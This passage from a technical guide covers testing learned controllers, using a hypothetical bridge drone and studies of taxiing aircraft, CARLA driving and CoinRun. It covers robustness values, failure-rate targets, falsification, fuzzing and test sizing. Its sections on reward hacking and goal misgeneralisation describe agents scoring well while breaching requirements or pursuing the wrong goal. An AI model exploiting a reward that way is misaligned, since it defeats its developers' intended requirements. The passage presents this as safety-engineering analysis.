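A hypothetical flight that comes no closer than 2.6 m has a robustness value of 0.6. One with a minimum of 2.2 m has 0.2, and one with a minimum of 1.9 m has −0.1, which is a breach even if the drone spent the rest of the flight at 3 m. The first two flights pass, but an extra 30 cm of drift would have made the second one fail. A search for failures can use these values to identify which passing flights came closest to failing.

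Averaging the values over many flights hides how many of them failed. The three flights have a mean robustness of 0.23, which looks good, but one of them broke the limit. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) gives an example from a simulated F-16 in which a learned policy controls the throttle. In the hardest test, the airspeed had to stay within 2 per cent of its target throughout the last five seconds. Two versions of the controller, with different safety filters, had the same mean robustness of 0.017, but one met the requirement in 15 of 20 runs and the other in 19. Twenty runs are too few to rank the filters with confidence, but they show that a mean can't replace a count of failures.

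The result of checking the formula also depends on how the tester measures d(t). A simulator provides the exact distance, while a real flight needs an instrument independent of the policy's camera. If the instrument takes ten readings a second and the hypothetical drone never exceeds 1 m/s, the drone can move 5 cm closer and back again between two readings. It could therefore breach the limit even if the logged minimum is 2.03 m, so the tester should either measure more often or require a logged minimum of at least 2.05 m.

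A drone that never takes off satisfies the distance requirement, so the developer also needs a requirement for the task, such as "for every wall panel, the drone eventually comes within 3.5 m of it". Reporting a separate robustness value for each requirement is better than joining the two with "and", because the safety target concerns only the distance. If joined requirements measure quantities with different units, the combined robustness value also depends on the choice of units. For example, a margin of 0.5 m/s is numerically smaller than one of 0.6 m, but the same speed written as 1.8 km/h is numerically larger.

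### A failure rate for flights

No developer can promise that a breach will never happen, so the requirement must state a tolerable rate. In civil aviation, the more severe the effect of a failure, the lower the rate allowed. The safety analysis for Pai's sign detector starts from a failure that regulators would class as minor, for which they allow a rate of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The analysis divides that allowance among the parts of the system and adjusts it for the number of signs on a typical flight, so the detector is allowed 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

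The invented drone's developer reasons in a similar way. Suppose the operator will accept one rotor strike in a million flights, and one in a hundred breaches of the 2 m limit ends in a strike. The target is then at most one breach per 10,000 flights within the declared domain. The one-in-a-hundred figure is an assumption that needs its own evidence. The number of flights needed to show that the drone meets the target is a statistical question for later.

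It is tempting to translate this target into an accuracy for single pictures, which are much easier to test. The chance of at least one wrong decision in a flight can't exceed the sum of the chances at its 6,000 steps, so if every wrong decision counts as a breach, the budget per decision is

(1 / 10,000) / 6,000 ≈ 1.7 in 100 million

A policy that achieves this rate meets the target no matter how its errors cluster. But the rate is stricter than necessary, because later actions correct most errors. From 3 m away, the drone would have to make eleven wrong moves in a row to break the limit. If errors were independent and a single correct decision undid all the drift before it, which are very generous assumptions, the drone could get almost one decision in five wrong and still meet its target.

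Neither figure is realistic. Successive inputs share three of their four frames, so glare that causes one error will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. The real budget lies between the two figures, which differ by a factor of more than ten million, and depends on how errors cluster and how well the policy recovers. Both can be measured only over whole flights, so the requirement applies to flights.

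Per-image targets are more useful where the system combines images by a fixed rule. Pai's detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if it appears in at least 6 of them, so a failure takes 7 or more misses. If p is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and misses are independent, then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the formula then gives about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore support an alert that fails less than once in 5,000 approaches.

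This depends heavily on independence, which Pai acknowledges does not hold for successive images from a moving camera. Suppose one sign in ten is so dirty that the network misses it in all 12 images. The network still misses only 10 per cent of images and meets its requirement, but the alert fails on 10 per cent of approaches, 500 times the target. Pai argues that independence is an acceptable assumption for setting the requirements but not for verifying them, so tests must use real sequences and check the complete alert as well as the individual images. The method is sound on that condition, but it then relies on the requirement for the complete alert to detect failures like those caused by the dirty signs.

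### Why the reward is not the requirement

The reward in reinforcement learning is already a formula for good behaviour, but one obstacle to using it as the requirement is that a breach can raise the total reward. In the hypothetical drone example described earlier, the shortcut scores higher because a breach deducts only 10 points and each extra metre inspected adds 1.

Skalse and colleagues defined this kind of fault in 2022, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates their definition. A proxy reward, the one used in training, is *hackable* if there are two policies where one gets a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the other. The drone policy that takes the shortcut and the one that does not are such a pair.

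Raising the penalty to 100 fixes that pair but not others. For example, a policy might fly slightly closer to the piers, inspect one extra metre on each flight and breach the limit once in 1,000 flights. Its expected penalty is 0.1 per flight and its gain is 1, so training favours it, although its breach rate is ten times the target. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 to discourage this policy, but a penalty that high may produce one that stays too far away to inspect anything. The requirement limits the breach rate regardless of what a breach would gain, whereas a penalty only subtracts from the reward and can be offset by extra inspection.

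*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) explains why the robustness value itself works poorly as a reward, although using it seems to remove the mismatch. Standard algorithms assume that the reward at each step depends on the current situation, but a minimum over a flight depends on its whole history. Once the hypothetical drone has dipped to 1.9 m, nothing it does later can raise the value, and any later approach that stays beyond 1.9 m leaves it unchanged. Maximising the average value can also favour a policy with large margins on a few flights and frequent violations on the rest.

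One remedy is to give the policy its history as an extra input, but long tasks make that input very large. Bozkurt and colleagues instead translate the requirement into a *reward machine*, a small automaton with clocks that tracks which parts of the requirement are still unresolved. Its state becomes part of the policy's input, so the policy has all the information the reward depends on. They designed the rewards so that a policy with a total reward of 1, the maximum, satisfies the requirement with probability 1. In their simulations, the method learned faster than existing approaches and satisfied long requirements more often. But a real training run may stop short of the maximum, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

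Jagabathula and colleagues turn the requirement into a *tube*, a region of permitted states that changes over time. Any path that stays inside the tube satisfies the requirement. The reward measures how far inside the tube the machine is, and the policy also receives the time as an input. They tried this on a wheeled robot, a cart balancing a pole and a spacecraft. They assumed that sensors measure the full physical state, but the bridge drone's camera does not.

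Even this reward does not always match the requirement. For box-shaped tubes, it adds the margins along each axis. With equal weights, a machine that is 0.1 m outside the tube on one axis and 0.5 m inside on the other earns +0.4, although it has left the tube. The version for round tubes avoids this by measuring a single distance from the centre, but moments well inside the tube can still offset a moment outside it in the same episode.

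Beirami and Islam kept the reward separate from the temporal-logic requirement. The reward combined tracking error, smoothness and a bonus for staying near the target speed, while the requirement was used for checking and for the safety filters. The unfiltered policy met the requirement in every normal run but in only 60 per cent of runs in the hardest test, which combined stronger disturbances with a tighter speed band. The drop therefore can't be attributed to the disturbances alone. Because the reward and requirement are separate, a developer can change the reward between training runs and still compare the resulting policies against the same requirement.

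### A correct reward and the wrong goal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes a badly specified goal from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns the wrong general lesson from its training. A reinforcement learning policy can misgeneralise in this way even when every reward was correct.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The policy received only pixels as input. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the episode, and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, and the coin was always at the far right, next to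 a wall.

The researchers then placed the coin at random. The character still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not favour either. To test whether the character was trying to reach the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made the wall permeable. The character ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which supports "go right" over "go to the wall".

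Langosco and colleagues also point to a way of telling the two faults apart. Bad behaviour scores well on the training reward if the reward is wrong, but badly if the policy has learned the wrong goal. Someone investigating a breach by the hypothetical drone can therefore compute the training reward for that flight for evidence of which fault was responsible, though a low score can also result from a lack of skill.

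In a later rerun, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a standard policy collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. A simple routine of moving right and jumping collected it by accident in 55.50 per cent, so the standard policy's score is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. Their own method reached 71.70 per cent after unrewarded practice in the new levels and one human choice between two candidate goals, but it is proprietary, so the result is hard for outsiders to check. Comparing a controller with a routine that ignores the goal is useful to any tester, because a pass rate means little without knowing what a policy that lacks the intended goal would score.

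More varied training helps, but nobody has found a share of unusual cases that is always enough. Langosco and colleagues saw a large improvement when just 2 per cent of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for a policy to find them anywhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested three maze tasks in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In two of them, however, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished that goal from the right one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough.

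They also explain why rare cases have so little effect. If only one training level in 1,000 separates the two goals, and the total reward for a level lies between 0 and 1, a policy with the wrong goal loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum may therefore never correct the wrong goal. Their remedy is to train on levels where the policy falls furthest below the best achievable score, so that the separating cases come up more often. This usually helped, but one version did worse than ordinary training on the most complex task, where it estimated the best achievable score poorly.

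Developers would also like to predict which wrong goal a policy will pick up. In one of the 2021 maze tests, a policy trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more in image-based mazes. They trained 108 policies, some on two goals in succession, and tested them with 276 pairs of objects. Goals from the first stage often persisted after the second. The choices were also fairly consistent, since a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. This suggests that a policy's training history can help predict its mistakes, at least in small mazes, but the conflicting results on colour and shape are a reason not to rely on a general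 rule.

The invented drone could fail in the same way. Suppose its reward correctly penalises every approach closer than 2 m, but every simulated bridge was darker than its background. A policy that moves away from dark areas would earn the same reward as one that moves away from bridges. The two policies would behave differently near a freshly painted white pier in front of a dark hillside, which falls within the declared domain because the pier is still concrete. The distance requirement needs no change because it applies to piers of any colour. The developer should add the contrast between bridge and background to the domain document, and run test flights in which the bridge is brighter than its background.

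## Searching for failures in simulation

Developers can write tests for situations they have already thought of, such as a white pier in front of a dark hillside, but testers also need to find failures that nobody has thought of. They do most of that work in a simulator, where breaching the 2 m limit can't destroy a real drone.

### The test loop

The tester first chooses the *scenario parameters*, the quantities to vary between flights, and gives each a range from the declared domain. For the invented bridge drone, these could be the height of the sun (15° to 60°), the wind speed (0 to 8 m/s) and how heavily the concrete is marked with dark streaks (0 for clean, 1 for badly stained). The simulator runs the closed loop for a whole flight, and software computes the robustness value, here the smallest distance minus 2 m. The tester, or a search program, uses this value to choose the next scenario.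 When testing reaches its set limit, the tester sorts the failures into groups and reruns them to check that they recur.

Four invented flights show how the scores steer the search:

| Flight | Sun | Wind | Streaks | Smallest distance | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 3 m/s | 0.2 | 2.9 m | 0.9 |
| 2 | 20° | 3 m/s | 0.2 | 2.5 m | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20° | 7 m/s | 0.2 | 2.6 m | 0.6 |
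| 4 | 20° | 3 m/s | 0.8 | 1.9 m | −0.1 |

Lowering the sun cuts the margin from 0.9 to 0.5, so the search keeps the low sun. More wind raises the margin slightly, because in this simulation it blows the drone away from the bridge. The search then returns the wind to 3 m/s and tries heavier streaks, and the fourth flight breaks the requirement. A tester who assumed the strongest permitted wind was the worst case could have missed this failure.

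A controller in a closed loop can recover from single wrong decisions. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) tested this in the driving simulator CARLA on a learned driver that sees only camera images. They ran it 1,000 times for 100 frames each and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. No runs ended in a collision when they forced one frame in 100, and only 11.5 per cent did when they forced half of the frames.

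A generative model can supply the images in place of a conventional renderer. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) tests a camera-based controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from nine starting positions, once with the true images and once with generated ones. The paths looked similar, but nine starts are too few to tell whether generated images preserve the rare details that cause failures, such as an odd marking on the ground.

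### Random, grid and directed search

Suppose a simulated ten-minute flight of the hypothetical drone takes one minute to compute. A grid with ten values for each of the three parameters needs 1,000 flights, which take about 17 hours. With six parameters, it needs a million flights, which take almost two years. Grids therefore suit problems with two or three parameters where the tester also wants to map how the margin changes.

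Random sampling lets the tester choose the number of flights, regardless of how many parameters there are. If the samples match the conditions of real use, the results can also be used to estimate the failure rate, which a search that targets failures cannot do directly. But when failures are rare, random sampling uses nearly all its flights on easy conditions.

Falsification directs the search. In its optimisation-based form, a program looks for the scenario x in the declared domain D with the smallest robustness value:

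minimise ρ(x) over x in D, and record a failure whenever ρ(x) < 0

The four flights were a crude version of this, with one parameter changed at a time. Bayesian optimisation needs fewer simulations. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries a scenario where the predicted score is low or very uncertain. This suits slow simulators and a moderate number of parameters, provided that the margin shrinks gradually as conditions get worse. If the drone fails at one precise combination of sun and streaks while every neighbouring flight scores 0.9, the scores contain no hint of where the failure is. The search can also settle on a scenario that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall, so testers restart it from several random points.

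Ready-made tools can search for failures in simulation. In *Verification of Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning Mechanisms in Autonomous Systems*, Seo (2022) connected one of them, VerifAI, to a reinforcement learning controller that balances a pole on a cart and another that controls the attitude of a simulated Cessna 172. Neither controller used a camera.

### The most likely way to fail

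Many different disturbances could push the hypothetical drone over its limit, and some are so improbable that a developer would waste effort on them. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

maximise p(a₁) · p(a₂) · … · p(aₙ), provided that the run ends in a failure

Here aᵢ is the disturbance at step i, such as a gust, and p(aᵢ) is its probability. Suppose that in any second a strong gust has a probability of 0.01 and a moderate one 0.2, and that either three strong gusts in a row or eight moderate ones would cause a breach. The three strong gusts have a probability of 1 in a million and the eight moderate ones about 2.6 in a million, so the developer should worry more about the moderate gusts.

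A second reinforcement learning program searches for failures by choosing disturbances as its actions. At each step its reward is log p(a), where p(a) is the probability of the chosen disturbance, so less probable disturbances earn lower rewards. If the run ends safely, the program receives a large penalty that grows with the remaining distance to a failure. The method suits disturbances that build up over time, but it needs realistic probabilities for them.

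*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied adaptive stress testing to an aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. A small neural network, trained by supervised learning, steered the aircraft using one wing-camera image per second. The team first ran 400 simulations from random positions under four kinds of cloud, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline.

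Next, the search disturbed the images. Even after shrinking, each image had 128 pixels, too many for the search to choose a value for each one. Marabou, a verification tool, therefore computed the disturbance that would change the steering most without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. The search then only had to choose a direction and a strength at each step. With a limit of 2.7 per cent of the brightness range, the search found no failure. At 2.8 per cent, the disturbances sent the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline in 26 steps, and at 4 per cent they did so in 11 steps.

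At 3.5 per cent, the search drove the aircraft off the taxiway by turning it right first and then sharply left. Pushing it steadily one way was not enough. As a baseline, the team replaced Marabou's disturbance at each step with the most effective of 5,000 random ones, and the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline. When they replayed the successful disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. A developer can, for example, add such crossings to the training data.

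The ranking by likelihood is less reliable because Julian and colleagues assumed that pixel changes follow a normal distribution, in which small changes are more common than large ones. They did not measure the changes that real cameras and taxiways produce. Under their assumption, the 11 strong disturbances were more likely than the 26 weaker ones. Measurements of dirt, puddles and skid marks could reverse that order.

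### Search methods for learned agents

Some methods use how reinforcement learning agents work. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) tests agents that play Super Mario Bros. A program first finds its own way through a level by trying moves and backing up whenever the character dies. Each place where it had to back up marks a *boundary state*, where the character can still survive but a wrong move can make death certain. The program then plays up to that state, hands control to the agent for 40 steps and records whether the character survives.

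A script could fly the invented drone to a point 2.2 m from a pier, facing it, and then hand control to the policy. The flight would also fill the policy's four-frame input with images captured on the way. The script needs to hand over at other distances too, because in the game, starting a few steps before or after a boundary state exposed failures that starting at the boundary state itself had not.

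*Fuzzing* starts from a pool of situations and makes small random changes to them. Pang and colleagues' tool picks a situation from the pool, preferring those where a small change has a large effect on the reward. In CARLA, it then slightly shifts the positions and angles of 100 vehicles and runs the agent. It adds the changed situation to the pool if the change lowered the agent's total reward or led to an unusual sequence of states, as judged by a statistical model of the sequences seen so far. A search for low rewards would tend to move away from breaches that raise the reward, such as the bridge drone's shortcut past a pier, so the robustness value is a better guide for finding those breaches.

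*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2022) presents STARLA, which creates new test episodes by joining the beginning of one episode to the end of another. It joins them at a point where the agent expects a similar reward for each action in both episodes. A classifier trained on earlier episodes predicts which combinations will fail. The tester then has to run those episodes, because the agent may not behave as the joined episode suggests.

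| Study | Agent | Budget | Failures found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappler and colleagues | Super Mario players | 10 attempts per test | Deaths in 10 to 38 per cent of attempts at boundary states, depending on the agent | No random testing |
| Pang and colleagues | Camera-only driver in CARLA | 12 hours, about 3,477 changed starts | About 162 collisions | One collision in 2 hours of random sampling |
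| Zolfagharian and colleagues | Pole balancing on a cart | 5,441 episodes | 2,367 | 1,789 with random testing |
| Zolfagharian and colleagues | Car climbing a hill | 2,948 episodes | 466 | 390 with random testing |

The STARLA figures leave out the 1,500 random episodes that each search needed to start. Counting these episodes towards the budget cuts the advantage over random testing from 32 to 25 per cent for the pole and from 19 to 11 per cent for the car. Under random testing, these agents failed in about 33 per cent of episodes for the pole and 13 per cent for the car, so a method that beats random testing on them may not do so on a drone that fails once in 10,000 flights. According to the paper, random testing could also do better than STARLA where simulation is fast, because it can run more episodes.

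In an independent check, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) found serious bugs in the original code and rewrote the method. They compared it with random testing and with a simpler fuzzer that leaves out MDPFuzz's main idea, judging how unusual each sequence is. Each method ran 5,000 tests on each of seven problems. Both fuzzers beat random testing on six, but the simpler one found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on all seven, and a third more in CARLA. On most problems, judging how unusual the sequences were took longer than running the tests.

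The seventh problem, landing a spacecraft, was the hardest, with failures in only about 0.5 per cent of the possible starts, and all three methods did equally well on it. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped four million starts and found that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, which a directed search should have been able to exploit. The spacecraft result is the most relevant to safety-critical controllers, because their failures ought to be rare. A tester can reasonably begin with random sampling and the simple fuzzer, and move to something more elaborate only if it beats both on the system in question.

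### Working backwards from the crash

A forward search renders hundreds of images for every run, and many runs pass through nearly the same places. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) avoids most of this repetition by placing a grid over the machine's physical states. The method renders one image per grid point and stores the controller's action for that image. After that, it needs only the stored actions and the equations of motion.

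Their first case is again a taxiing aircraft with a camera on its right wing. Three numbers describe its state, namely the distance from the centreline, the position along the runway and the heading. A network estimates the first and the last of these, and an ordinary formula turns the estimates into steering. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 m or more from the centreline. Let l(x) be the margin left in state x, which is 10 minus the distance from the centreline. The value of a starting state is the smallest margin on the run that begins there:

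V(x) = min over time of l(state at that time)

The robustness value of a run is the smallest margin at any state in it. The program computes it backwards, because the value of a state is the smaller of its own margin and the value of the next state. For example, if the limit is 10 m, an aircraft 8 m from the centreline has a margin of 2 m. But if the stored action takes it to a state with a value of −0.3 m, its value is −0.3 m, and the program can classify this start as a failure without simulating the rest of the run. The starts with a value of zero or less form the *backward reachable tube*.

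The grid had 101 points in each direction, just over a million in total, and the analysis took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every starting point would have taken 67.5 days at 6 seconds per run. That estimate matches about a million runs, but the paper gives the number of starting points as about 100,000, which would take about a week. The analysis is much faster than simulation with either number.

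They also computed the tube assuming perfect estimates of position and heading. Some starting states still led to failure, so the network did not cause those failures. The other failures had several causes. When the aircraft was near the edge of the runway and pointing outwards, little of the runway was in the camera's view and the network's estimates were poor. The network also performed worse to the right of the centreline than to the left, because the camera was mounted on the right wing.

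The third cause, which would have been hard to guess, was a marking at the side of the runway. At one place the network mistook it for the centreline and steered the aircraft off course. In a test of this explanation, the aircraft taxied correctly once the marking was covered in the image with a runway-coloured patch. It also taxied correctly there at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Elsewhere, darkness hid the centreline and caused failures that did not occur in the morning. A random search needed an average of 145 simulations to find the runway-marking failure once.

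The second case is a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal in an office. A network takes the camera image and outputs the next point to drive to, and a conventional planner works out the path. The state has five numbers, so the grid grew to about 24 million points and the analysis took 6.5 days. Simulating every run would have taken about 11,000 days, an estimate extrapolated from ten runs.

The robot clipped table corners and chair legs because close obstacles blocked its view and the network did not turn it far enough. It also tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow. In one corridor it drove into a wall, although it handled other walls well. When Chakraborty and Bansal recoloured that wall to match another, the network proposed a sensible point on the floor. The network also ignored a glass door through which the ground was visible.

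The same procedure would work for a policy that turns pixels directly into moves, since it needs only the action in each state. The bridge drone's four stacked frames complicate the computation because the network's input depends on where the drone has just been. With three possible moves and no wind, each position has 27 recent histories, so the program would have to run the network 27 times per grid point. It could reuse pictures from neighbouring points, but gusts would add many more histories. Each tube also applies to only one environment, so a different sun angle or a more heavily streaked bridge needs new pictures and a new computation. The procedure can also miss a detail that matters only between two grid points.

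### Sorting the failures

Before a developer changes anything, the tester has to check that a reported failure is the policy's fault. If a scenario starts the hypothetical drone 2.05 m from a pier, drifting towards it in a gust, any controller will breach the limit. The tester can rerun the scenario with a script that always moves away from the pier. If the script also breaches the limit, the policy is probably not at fault, though the developer may need to restrict where flights can start. Studies try to exclude such cases in advance. Pang and colleagues started their car at a standstill and relied on the simulator to keep other vehicles from causing a crash, so that staying put was always safe. Tappler and colleagues left out positions from which death was unavoidable.

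Other apparent failures come from the simulator or the test software. A missing surface could make a pier invisible to the drone's camera but still solid, so the policy would not be at fault for hitting it. The replication of the fuzzer found a real example in one of the original test problems, where the program stored references to starting situations instead of copies. Each run changed the stored situation, so the pool filled with the final states of runs, including collisions, which the fuzzer then used as new starting points. Testers can catch many such faults by replaying the failure, inspecting the camera images and repeating the run in a second simulator. Whether a genuine failure in simulation would also happen at a real bridge depends on the simulation gap.

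Replaying is not always simple. According to Mazouni and Gotlieb, other cars in CARLA choose their direction at junctions at random, and a tester cannot control this, so the same start can lead to a collision once and not again. The number of repetitions needed to see an outcome of probability p again with confidence c is

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

Tappler and colleagues use this formula to decide how often to repeat each move. If a gust makes the hypothetical drone fail in one run out of ten, a tester needs 22 repetitions to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing the failure again. A developer who stops after five tries has a 59 per cent chance of dismissing a real fault.

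The opposite mistake is to count one fault many times, which makes raw failure counts a poor way to rank search methods. A fuzzer that has found the breach at 20° will soon find 60 more between 19° and 21°, all with the same cause. In CARLA, a plot of the failures suggested that the fuzzers concentrated on a few clusters while random testing found a wider variety, though such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and can mislead.

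Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to tell failed episodes from successful ones, so that they could group failures by cause. One rule covered runs in which the cart was near the right-hand end of its track while the pole leaned steeply to the right. The agent then had to push right to save the pole and ran off the end. The rules had a median precision of about 99 per cent for the pole and 96 per cent for the car, but they describe when an agent fails and do not prove why. To establish the cause, a tester has to change one thing and run the scenario again, as with the patch over the runway marking. If, for example, removing a girder's shadow from the drone's flight 4 raises the robustness value from −0.1 to 0.5, then the shadow contributed to the breach and the streaks alone do not explain it.

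### Coverage that does not track safety

Testers would like a way to measure whether they have searched enough. Neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that the tests have activated, has no link to the requirements, and Tappler and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned its adequacy. It is also based on individual inputs, whereas a closed-loop failure develops over many. Pang and colleagues found that runs ending in a crash activated neurons in different patterns from normal runs. This may help a monitor recognise trouble, but testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Pang and colleagues' measure of unusual sequences covered whole runs, but using it did not uncover more failures in the replication.

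Scenario coverage is easier to interpret because it uses the terms of the declared domain. The invented drone's tester could divide the sun's height into five bands, the wind into four and the streaks into five, which gives 100 combinations. One flight in each achieves full coverage. Suppose the drone fails in only one combination, and only in half of each of its three bands. The failures then fill an eighth of that combination, so a single random flight there has an 87.5 per cent chance of missing them. Scenario coverage helps testers find untested conditions, but a serious fault can remain undetected even with full coverage.

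### After a fix, and after a search that finds nothing

The usual repair is to train the network further on the failures. Pang and colleagues tried this on a network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They hand-labelled the frames from crashes with actions that would have avoided the collision, mixed in ordinary runs and retrained the network. A new 12-hour search found 29 crashes instead of 139, and the average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts barely changed. A new search is much better evidence than replaying the old crashes. But both searches used the same fuzzer with the same settings, so any kind of failure that the fuzzer tends to miss would have been missed both times.

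The drone's developer often cannot label the right action, but can add the failed scenarios to the training simulator and let the policy practise on them. The retrained policy may then pass all 60 scenarios in which breaches were recorded, simply because it has learned to back away from the streaks on that particular simulated bridge. The developer should therefore keep some groups of failures out of training, and test the new policy with a different search method and on bridges that were not used in training. The developer should also repeat the flights that passed before. This work can take a long time for a large policy, as the CARLA driver's initial training alone took 57 days.

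A search that finds no failures does not show that none remain. The aircraft completed the 400 taxiing runs without failure before the stress test drove it off the taxiway. That stress test found no failure at a pixel limit of 2.7 per cent, but it started the aircraft near the centreline and did not cover starts 5 m to one side. In the comparison of true and generated images, the aircraft stayed safely on the runway from all nine starts, but Katz and colleagues stated that this gave no guarantee because they had not tried every path. Chakraborty and Bansal later worked backwards on the same taxiing problem and found whole regions of unsafe starts.

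Suppose failures fill one thousandth of the invented drone's parameter space. A thousand random flights have a 37 per cent chance of missing them all. A directed search may do better, but it may also use most of its thousand flights near a harmless local minimum where the margin never falls below 0.2. Both searches vary only the parameters the tester has listed. No number of flights varying the sun, wind and streaks would find the failure at the white pier, because the bridge's colour was not listed.

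## From test results to a failure rate

A search can show that the hypothetical bridge drone sometimes breaches its 2 m limit, but the requirement is a rate of at most one breach in 10,000 flights. To check that rate, the tester has to sample conditions as they occur in ordinary use, instead of searching for the worst ones, and work out how many flights without a breach are enough.

### What a run of clean flights proves

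Let p be the chance that a flight breaches the limit. If flights are independent, n of them in a row are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An invented drone that breaches its limit exactly once in 10,000 flights has a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 clean flights, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. The tester therefore makes n so large that a drone at the limit would rarely get through:

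(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0001 this gives 29,956 flights. At ten minutes each, they take about 5,000 hours, or just over four years at 20 flights a day. A drone with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, n ≈ 3/p.

The tester can now claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the drone's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. This means that a drone with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass the test no more than one time in 20. It does not mean that this particular drone has a 95 per cent chance of meeting its target, because that probability also depends on how good the drone was likely to be before the test. Testers can choose a different confidence level, and Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the car industry sometimes uses 50 per cent for components. That would cut the invented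 drone's test to 6,932 flights, but a drone with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then pass half the time.

If breaches occur, the tester adds up the probabilities of seeing k or fewer of them and again requires a total of at most 0.05:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, for i from 0 to k

For the invented drone, the required number of flights rises quickly:

| Breaches allowed | Flights needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 100,000 |
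|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 97% |

A drone with half the target failure rate will usually fail all three tests. The developer needs either a policy far better than required or a much longer test.

### When the count is valid

The calculation assumes that the test flights meet each condition as often as real flights do, since the rate depends on that mix.

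Independence is harder to achieve. Suppose the hypothetical drone flies 1,000 times at each of 30 bridges, and that one bridge in 20 has white piers, where the policy fails on a tenth of its flights. The overall failure rate is then 50 in 10,000, or 50 times the target. Yet there is a 21 per cent chance that none of the 30 bridges has white piers, in which case all 30,000 flights may well succeed. The sample size for this fault is 30, because all flights at a bridge share the same piers. In a simulator, two flights with the same settings and random seed are identical and count as one.

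The tester must also fix the length of the test in advance. If a breach occurs during the planned 29,956 flights and the tester extends the test to 47,400, a drone at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Choosing among candidates has a similar effect. If a developer trains 20 policies, all exactly at the limit, and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

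The count should exclude flights from a directed search. If the invented drone breaches the limit in 60 of a search's 1,000 flights, that 6 per cent is not an estimate of its failure rate, because the search kept returning to low sun and dark streaks after the drone did badly in them. The failures are still useful for estimating the rate if the developer can say how common those conditions are. If they occur in 0.1 per cent of real flights and the drone fails half of a fresh set of random tests within them, its overall failure rate is at least 5 in 10,000, which is above the target however well it flies in other conditions.

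### Why a repair restarts the count

Suppose the hypothetical drone breaches its limit after 25,000 flights without a breach, and the developer retrains the policy on that failure. The 25,000 flights tested the old weights. The retrained policy may handle the old failure but fail somewhere new, so its count of flights without a breach starts at zero.

Software engineers have long hoped to get around this with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the improvement from one repair to the next and extrapolate to the latest version. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), tried such models on six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. The fitted curve predicted that the program would reach the reliability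 they wanted for flight control after 23 repairs. But the later faults are so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Even this estimate assumes that the curve holds perfectly, and there is less reason to expect a smooth curve from a network, because one round of training can change every weight.

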